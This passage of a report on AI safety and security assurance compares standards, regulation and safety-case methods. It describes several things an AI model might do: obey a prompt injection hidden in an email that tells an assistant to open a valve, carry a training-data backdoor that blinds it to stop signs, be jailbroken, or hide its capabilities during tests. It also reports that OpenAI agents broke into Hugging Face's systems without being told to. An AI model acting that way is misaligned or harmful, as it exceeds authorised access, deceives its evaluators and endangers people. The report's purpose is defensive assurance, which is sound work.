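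Evidence about attacks therefore has to describe the effort made to find them. For example, a report might state that two specialists with a copy of the network searched for four weeks and found no sticker smaller than 20 centimetres that hides a stop sign. An assessor can judge such a statement, although it is not a probability and it goes out of date. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that the verification team design its own attacks and use software that searches for attacks automatically. It also reports that researchers had not got much beyond 70% correct answers under attack on RobustBench, an established test of resistance to altered images.

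### Two standards for one network

ISO/PAS 8800 is a safety specification. As Hawkins presents it, engineers must trace each requirement on the AI system to a safety requirement or a known cause of error, analyse the data for gaps that could lead to a violation, and give every test a pass or fail criterion. They must also tell the vehicle's designers if the system meets its requirements under only some of its intended conditions. His example covers errors caused by the network not learning its task well enough and does not include an attacker.

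*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) is a security standard that ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, adopted in December 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on guidelines from British and American cyber security agencies and a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal.

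| | ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins applies it | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Errors in what the network has learned | Attacks, such as poisoned data and hidden instructions in a model's input |
| Training data | Find gaps and labelling errors that could make the vehicle unsafe | Protect the data, secure the supply chain and document the sources |
| Testing | Show that each safety requirement holds in the stated conditions | Test and evaluate the system's security |
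| After release | Correct the data when problems appear in use | Monitor behaviour and supply security updates |

The two cover some of the same subjects, but their methods barely overlap, and the ETSI standard's references include no functional-safety standard. To that extent, safety and security are again being treated separately. The stop-sign network is an example of where this could cause harm.

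Suppose an attacker plants a yellow-square backdoor by placing 50 mislabelled stop signs among the 52,000 images. If the safety team checks 500 labels at random, the chance that it sees none of the 50 is about 62%. If it does find one, it will probably assume the label is a careless mistake and correct it without telling the security team, which might have asked who supplied the image.

The truck's network raises a similar problem. The safety team reuses it because the scenes are alike, but that similarity is not evidence of who trained the network or whether it contains a backdoor. The ETSI principle on supply chains covers these questions, though someone has to put the answers into the safety case.

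Updates are harder still, because a change impact analysis does little to narrow what must be retested. Retraining a network to resist a new sticker may alter all of its weights, and nobody can identify the part that recognises stop signs and show that it is unchanged. The team has to repeat at least the verification and deployment tests.

The National Academies propose that engineers divide the system's operating conditions into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and include attacks among them. This would help the safety and security teams, who could then attach their tests to the same list. The list would include attacks such as a sticker on a stop sign, as well as conditions such as fog or a broken lamp.

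### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers both safety and security. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backups or fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts to alter their behaviour, with measures where appropriate against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

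The article sets no numbers. Harmonised standards were meant to give providers the detail, but they were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the delay as one reason for amending the Act. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

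The amendment also clarifies which systems count as safety components. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for convenience or better performance do not have one. Engineers should still ask what an attacker could do with such a system, because an attacker could use it in ways the provider did not intend.

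The AI Act's requirements reach cars, trains and aircraft only when the EU writes them into the separate approval laws for those products, so Article 15 will not apply directly to the braking car. The Omnibus moves machinery into the same group, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that machinery has no harmonised AI standards yet, and that manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act in the meantime.

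Other sectors have guidance of varying force. In aviation, EASA published a concept paper in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American body SAE took on a process standard for learned components in 2019. For equipment in general, ISO and IEC issued a technical report, TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts AI technologies into those for which existing functional-safety standards are sufficient, those for which known additional methods could close the gap, and those for which no such methods exist. The report is advisory, so a manufacturer can't be certified against it. The National Academies single out UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, as a good example of how to build a safety case.

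### Components already in use

The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because training tends to sacrifice rare cases for common ones and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all conditions. They want designers to specify the required accuracy for each scenario and verify it across the full range of intended use. Some assumptions cannot be checked in advance. For example, a network that should raise an alarm at unfamiliar objects can be tested only on objects that somebody thought of.

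Regulators have nonetheless approved learned components where the consequences of an error are limited. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist having to read them. The evidence was a trial of 900 patients at ten clinics. The software identified about 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the others.

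Missing 13% of cases is acceptable for the eye test, though it would not be for a brake that has to detect pedestrians, because the disease usually develops slowly, patients with a negative result are tested again within about a year, and many would otherwise have had no test. The 900 patients were also a fair sample of the people the software would be used on, and they had no reason to try to cause a wrong result.

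Evidence collection continues after approval. Paterson and colleagues describe how engineers applied AMLAS to an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, which is in clinical trials and already in clinical use. During use, a hazard emerged that the designers had not foreseen. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. A test that counts correct diagnoses would record such a case as a success, so the team had to reconsider its hazard analysis.

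## Do these methods carry over to general-purpose AI?

Unlike the stop-sign network and the eye-disease software, a general-purpose model has no fixed job. The large language model behind a chatbot, for example, can draft a contract, answer a medical question or operate other software for its user. Developers of general-purpose models have started to borrow safety cases and other methods from critical-systems engineers, but they often mean something different by "safety" than those engineers do.

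### What the words cover

Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop security-informed safety cases, wrote *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* with John Rushby. The paper describes security as the reverse of safety, because security concerns harm the environment may do to the system rather than harm the system may do to its environment.

A chatbot that tells somebody how to build a weapon doesn't fit either of these meanings of safety and security well, because the user hasn't damaged the chatbot and perhaps no part of it has failed. AI developers still usually count this as a safety problem. According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), a broad definition of AI safety could include such instructions, while a narrower one might leave out ethical concerns such as bias.

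"Safety" has a wider meaning for general-purpose AI, which changes what a borrowed method is for. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to argue that a model is unable to help with serious cyber attacks. A car's safety case starts from states of the car that could lead to an accident, whereas this one starts from what the model can do. It does not address whether the model gives wrong advice about a drug dose, though readers might expect a "safety case" to cover that too.

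Using one word for two things can also hide gaps in an argument. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026) gives an example from Chinese, in which engineers translate both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*. A safety case claims that a self-driving car has a countermeasure for every identified hazard. An attacker who gets past the signature check on a software update could change how the car perceives the road, which would defeat the claim. Reviewers who call everything *anquan* may ask whether the hazard list is complete but never ask for evidence about the signature check. Zhao concludes that engineers must separate the two concepts before they can analyse them together.

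English speakers who use "AI safety" for everything run the same risk. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) notes that people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. The British government's testing body changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

### Four questions for AI developers

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their paper for a conference on *AI safety frameworks*, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks. They ask four questions about these frameworks.

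The first is what counts as the system. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. By that standard, a language model is more like a grade of steel. Its maker can show that it is good quality, but nobody can assess its safety until someone has built something with it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the analysis to cover the product's users and the service that delivers it, including how updates reach customers.

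They also ask how good the system has to be. Small risks can become intolerable when a product repeats them on a vast scale. If testers send a chatbot 10,000 requests and get no harmful answer, the arithmetic in the previous section lets them claim with 95% confidence that fewer than three in 10,000 requests produce one. At 100 million requests a day, that still allows for nearly 30,000 harmful answers daily. Even this estimate holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones.

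The third question is how the stakes should affect development. An everyday program might fail once in 1,000 hours, whereas the target for catastrophic failures in aircraft is less than one in a billion hours, a rate a million times lower. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers can't close this gap by trying harder with everyday methods. They recommend putting a simple, thoroughly checked guard around the AI component, like the runtime monitors described earlier. None of the company or national frameworks they had examined by late 2024 mentioned such designs. Those frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding the henhouse.

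Finally, they ask how much confidence anyone should have in an estimated failure rate, which is a separate judgement from the rate itself. They think *red-teaming*, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour, gives very low confidence because there is no theory for predicting behaviour in use from the test results. An argument from design can be much stronger. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core doesn't hold enough fissile material, and this argument doesn't need a probability. Similarly, an AI assistant with no access to a bank account can't empty it, whereas one that has access but is trained to refuse such requests might.

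On security, they propose extending a practice from nuclear engineering. Reactor designers choose *design basis events*, the worst credible events that the plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. A *design basis threat* is the equivalent for attackers, so one analysis can cover both kinds of danger. They acknowledge that it may be difficult to list enough events to cover the possibilities for AI.

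McDermid also looks at safety and security together, and sees AI as a challenge to each discipline and to the two combined, as well as a source of opportunities. His paper offers a structure for thinking about the overlap and is meant to inform a research agenda, so it doesn't give engineers a method to apply. According to the University of York's *CfAA team brings fresh perspectives to Safety Critical Systems Symposium* (2025), his talk prompted a discussion about language models in safety-critical systems.

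### The BIG argument

A more complete proposal comes from McDermid's group at York. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, set out a "balanced, integrated and grounded" safety case, which links four arguments:

| Argument | What it has to show |
|---|---|
| Ethics | The benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed |
| System | The whole product is safe enough, both inside and outside its intended conditions |
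| Purpose-specific model | A model trained for one task meets the safety requirements that the system places on it, as in AMLAS |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, either because it lacks the dangerous ones or because controls reduce the risk |

None of the four is about security. Attacks appear mainly in the last row, as misuse of a model's capabilities, with red-teaming as part of the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the US AI Safety Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model released in 2024, with *jailbreaks* (inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards), and the model could then help with potentially harmful requests. Habli and colleagues treat this as a reason for further controls outside the model.

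They conclude that safety and security assurance should be more closely integrated because of the cyber risks of advanced models, but they don't say how. A manufacturer using their structure would still have to mark the claims that an attack could invalidate, as the McMaster group does.

The safety case itself also has weak empirical support. Habli and colleagues report criticism that there is little robust evidence that it works as a regulatory approach, and say that in practice industries adopt it because it seems sensible. It can also degenerate into paperwork, as a review found after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006.

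### Hazards without a purpose

The York paper also shows how much a fixed purpose helps engineers. One of its examples is software that recommends doses of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in dose can harm the patient. The team defined "sudden" as a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses, then compared the software's recommendations with clinicians' decisions for the same patients.

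| Who chose the doses | Share with a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 3% |
| Original software | 35% |
| Software after retraining | 8% |

The harm to the patient led to a limit on the dose, and that limit led to a change in training. The team retrained the software with a penalty for sudden changes and with the relative change in dose as an input. The results were still worse than the clinicians', but the size of the gap was clear to everyone.

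The developer of a general-purpose model can't begin this chain, because it doesn't know that a hospital will use the model to recommend doses. The hospital or its supplier has to do the hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask which general claims about a model would be most useful to people who build products with it. One might be that the developer never changes the model without notice, since any change could invalidate the hospital's tests. They also suggest that developers work through a few representative uses in full.

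Habli and colleagues add that some behaviour is worrying in any setting, such as a model hiding its capabilities during tests. They want developers to show with high confidence that a model doesn't behave this way, and to assess the safety risk once someone has chosen a use for it.

### Text that is both data and command

In the braking car, a radar message contains a number in a fixed place. An attacker can falsify the number, but the computer will still treat it as a distance. A language model lacks this protection because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it reads all arrive as text, and it has only learned from examples which parts to act on. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker uses this weakness by hiding a command in text that the model will read.

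Suppose an AI assistant at a chemical plant reads contractors' emails and can also operate valves. An attacker sends an email saying "open valve 4", and the assistant opens it. A digital signature wouldn't necessarily help, because it proves which account sent the email, not whether the assistant should obey it. The attacker may have taken over a contractor's account, or the contractor may have innocently forwarded the attacker's text.

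The same thing can happen without an attacker. A genuine manual might contain the instruction "to drain the tank, open valve 4", and the assistant might open the valve when an operator had only asked for a summary. The safety and security teams would find the same hazard, and one remedy could work for both teams.

The remedy has to sit outside the model. Let *u* = 0 at the start of a session, when the assistant has received only the operator's own words. Ordinary software around the model then enforces two rules:

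- When the assistant reads any outside text, *u* becomes 1.
- A valve command passes only if *u* = 0 or the operator has approved that command.

An engineer can prove that text read during the session cannot cause a valve to move without an operator's approval. The proof assumes the model may issue any command, so it doesn't depend on the model detecting malicious text. It requires that *u* returns to 0 only after the software has erased the assistant's memory, including any saved notes, because an injected command could survive there. The rule also wouldn't cover poisoned training data, which reached the model before the session began.

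The drawback is inconvenience. An assistant that reads email all day will almost always have *u* = 1, so the operator must approve nearly every command. Someone who approves a hundred commands in a shift may stop reading them, much as people ignore repeated false alarms.

### When nobody ordered the attack

An *AI agent* is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cyber abilities. Nobody had told them to attack the company. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that an OpenAI agent also accessed information on an Australian government website without authorisation.

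These cases are hard to classify because the difference between an accident and an attack depends on intent. Hugging Face's security staff had to respond to an intrusion. For OpenAI, the same event was closer to an accident, because its own system had caused harm that no person intended. People disagree about whether an agent can have intentions of its own, but engineers can do much of their work without settling that question.

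An AI agent can search for a weakness as a human attacker does, so fault rates are just as misleading for the agent as for the attacker. Attacker profiles don't fit well either, because they describe the resources and skills of people who might want to cause harm.

Methods that model only what can happen carry over better. In STPA, a command can be unsafe regardless of who intended it. The simplex proofs let the network do anything within stated limits, and an attack event in Event-B doesn't include a motive. The difficulty is stating the limits. A network in a car may have three possible outputs, but an agent that writes and runs its own programs has no short list of possible actions. The charger's safety proof assumed that no attacker has the key. With an agent on the same computer, the engineer must also show that the agent can't find the key.

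Unlike people who defend against human attackers, developers can run the same agent thousands of times and count how often it behaves in a given way. These counts are of little use, however, if the agent behaves differently when tested, which is why Habli and colleagues single out hidden behaviour.

WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the British government is preparing for serious incidents with autonomous AI and is concerned about both failures and malicious use. The government plans to develop procedures for containing such an incident and supporting the people affected, according to The Tribune. Responders can cut off an agent's access and save its logs before anyone decides whether the incident was an attack. At the Polish heating plant, staff assumed the incident was a fault and erased the logs.

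### Proof against a model of the world

Some researchers want stronger evidence than tests can give, and have proposed *guaranteed safe AI*. In this approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system's actions satisfy the specification in that world model.

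For example, suppose a transformer supplies a street where the houses use at most 260 kilowatts (kW) and each electric car charger uses at most 7 kW. An AI system proposes which cars should charge at each moment. The specification is that the total load never exceeds the transformer's capacity of 500 kW. With 34 cars charging, the load is at most 260 + 34 × 7 = 498 kW, so the verifier can accept any plan that charges no more than 34 cars at once, without checking how the AI system chose them.

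The proof depends on the accuracy of its figures. If electric heating raises the houses' demand to 300 kW on an unusually cold evening, the load reaches 538 kW under a plan the verifier has accepted. If an intruder makes ten chargers report that they are off while they are still charging, the load can reach 568 kW even on an ordinary evening.

The best-known attempt to develop this approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British programme. ARIA, the government research agency that runs it, originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for numerical guarantees like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In 2024, t3n's *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren* described such gatekeepers as purely hypothetical and noted that formal verification worked only on fairly small systems.

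ARIA has since stopped investing in specialised AI systems to use the programme's mathematical tools and has put more effort into the tools themselves. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ARIA made this change because general AI models had advanced faster than expected. In 2026 ARIA also moved the main focus of the programme's applications to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme, now directed by Nora Ammann, aims to build a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance and show its value in cybersecurity.

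ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that the original idea failed. But the programme may now produce less evidence about physical systems. Software may also be easier to start with, because a program's code determines much of what it does, whereas the amount of power a street will use has to be estimated.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that guaranteed safe AI covers only part of safety engineering. They divide the traditional process into eight steps and find three in the proposal: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements, and verifying that the system meets them. The proposal doesn't explicitly include hazard analysis, the overall assurance case, or *requirements validation* (checking that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards). They consider these steps the hardest and the most likely to fail. By their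 account, all accidents of modern aircraft have involved a failure to validate the requirements, and none has come from a failure of verification.

The objection is strongest for a general-purpose model. A chatbot's answer can affect anyone who reads it, so the world model would have to predict what people do with advice, and the specification would have to define harm. This is the same problem as specifying "pedestrian", on a much larger scale. An error in the world model would also be hard to notice, because every proof would still succeed.

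Supporters can reply that narrow uses may be enough. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two such early projects, on automated business processes and coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries in Britain's power grid. The grid researchers argue that a lack of safety guarantees has kept the industry from adopting the type of AI they study.

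In the street example, a narrow use lets engineers measure what they would otherwise have to assume. If a meter shows that the houses are using 300 kW, the verifier can lower the limit to 28 cars, for a total of 496 kW. The proof then assumes that the meter is correct and that the load can't rise by more than 4 kW before the next reading, though engineers would probably leave a larger margin. They can test those assumptions and protect the meter against tampering.

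This seems a good answer for the grid, and it fits Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to study representative uses and surround AI with guards. But it doesn't make the underlying model safe for other purposes, because the gatekeeper doesn't stop someone from using the same model elsewhere to plan a cyber attack.

Another option is to build AI components that are easier to verify. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports that DARPA, the US defence research agency, has invited proposals for components that tightly combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning. The agency wants the speed and flexibility of machine learning together with the proofs that automated reasoning can provide.

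### What the EU Code of Practice borrows

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, has a safety and security chapter that applies to the most capable models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the chapter's commitment on who is responsible for managing these risks closely resembles practice in safety-critical industries.

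Commitment 8 requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities. Roughly, *risk ownership* means managing a particular risk, *support and monitoring* means helping the owners and tracking the risk, *assurance* means checking whether the measures are adequate, and *oversight* means supervising all of this at the highest level of the organization. For the risk that an agent breaks into another company's computers, the head of the agent team might be the owner, while a separate audit team provides assurance.

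Critical-systems engineers separate these roles because people easily overlook mistakes in their own work. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the required independence between developers and verifiers depends on how critical the system is.

The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. It must describe the allocation in a single Safety and Security Framework that covers both subjects. But the commitment concerns people and resources, so a provider could fully meet it without having a target failure rate for its model.
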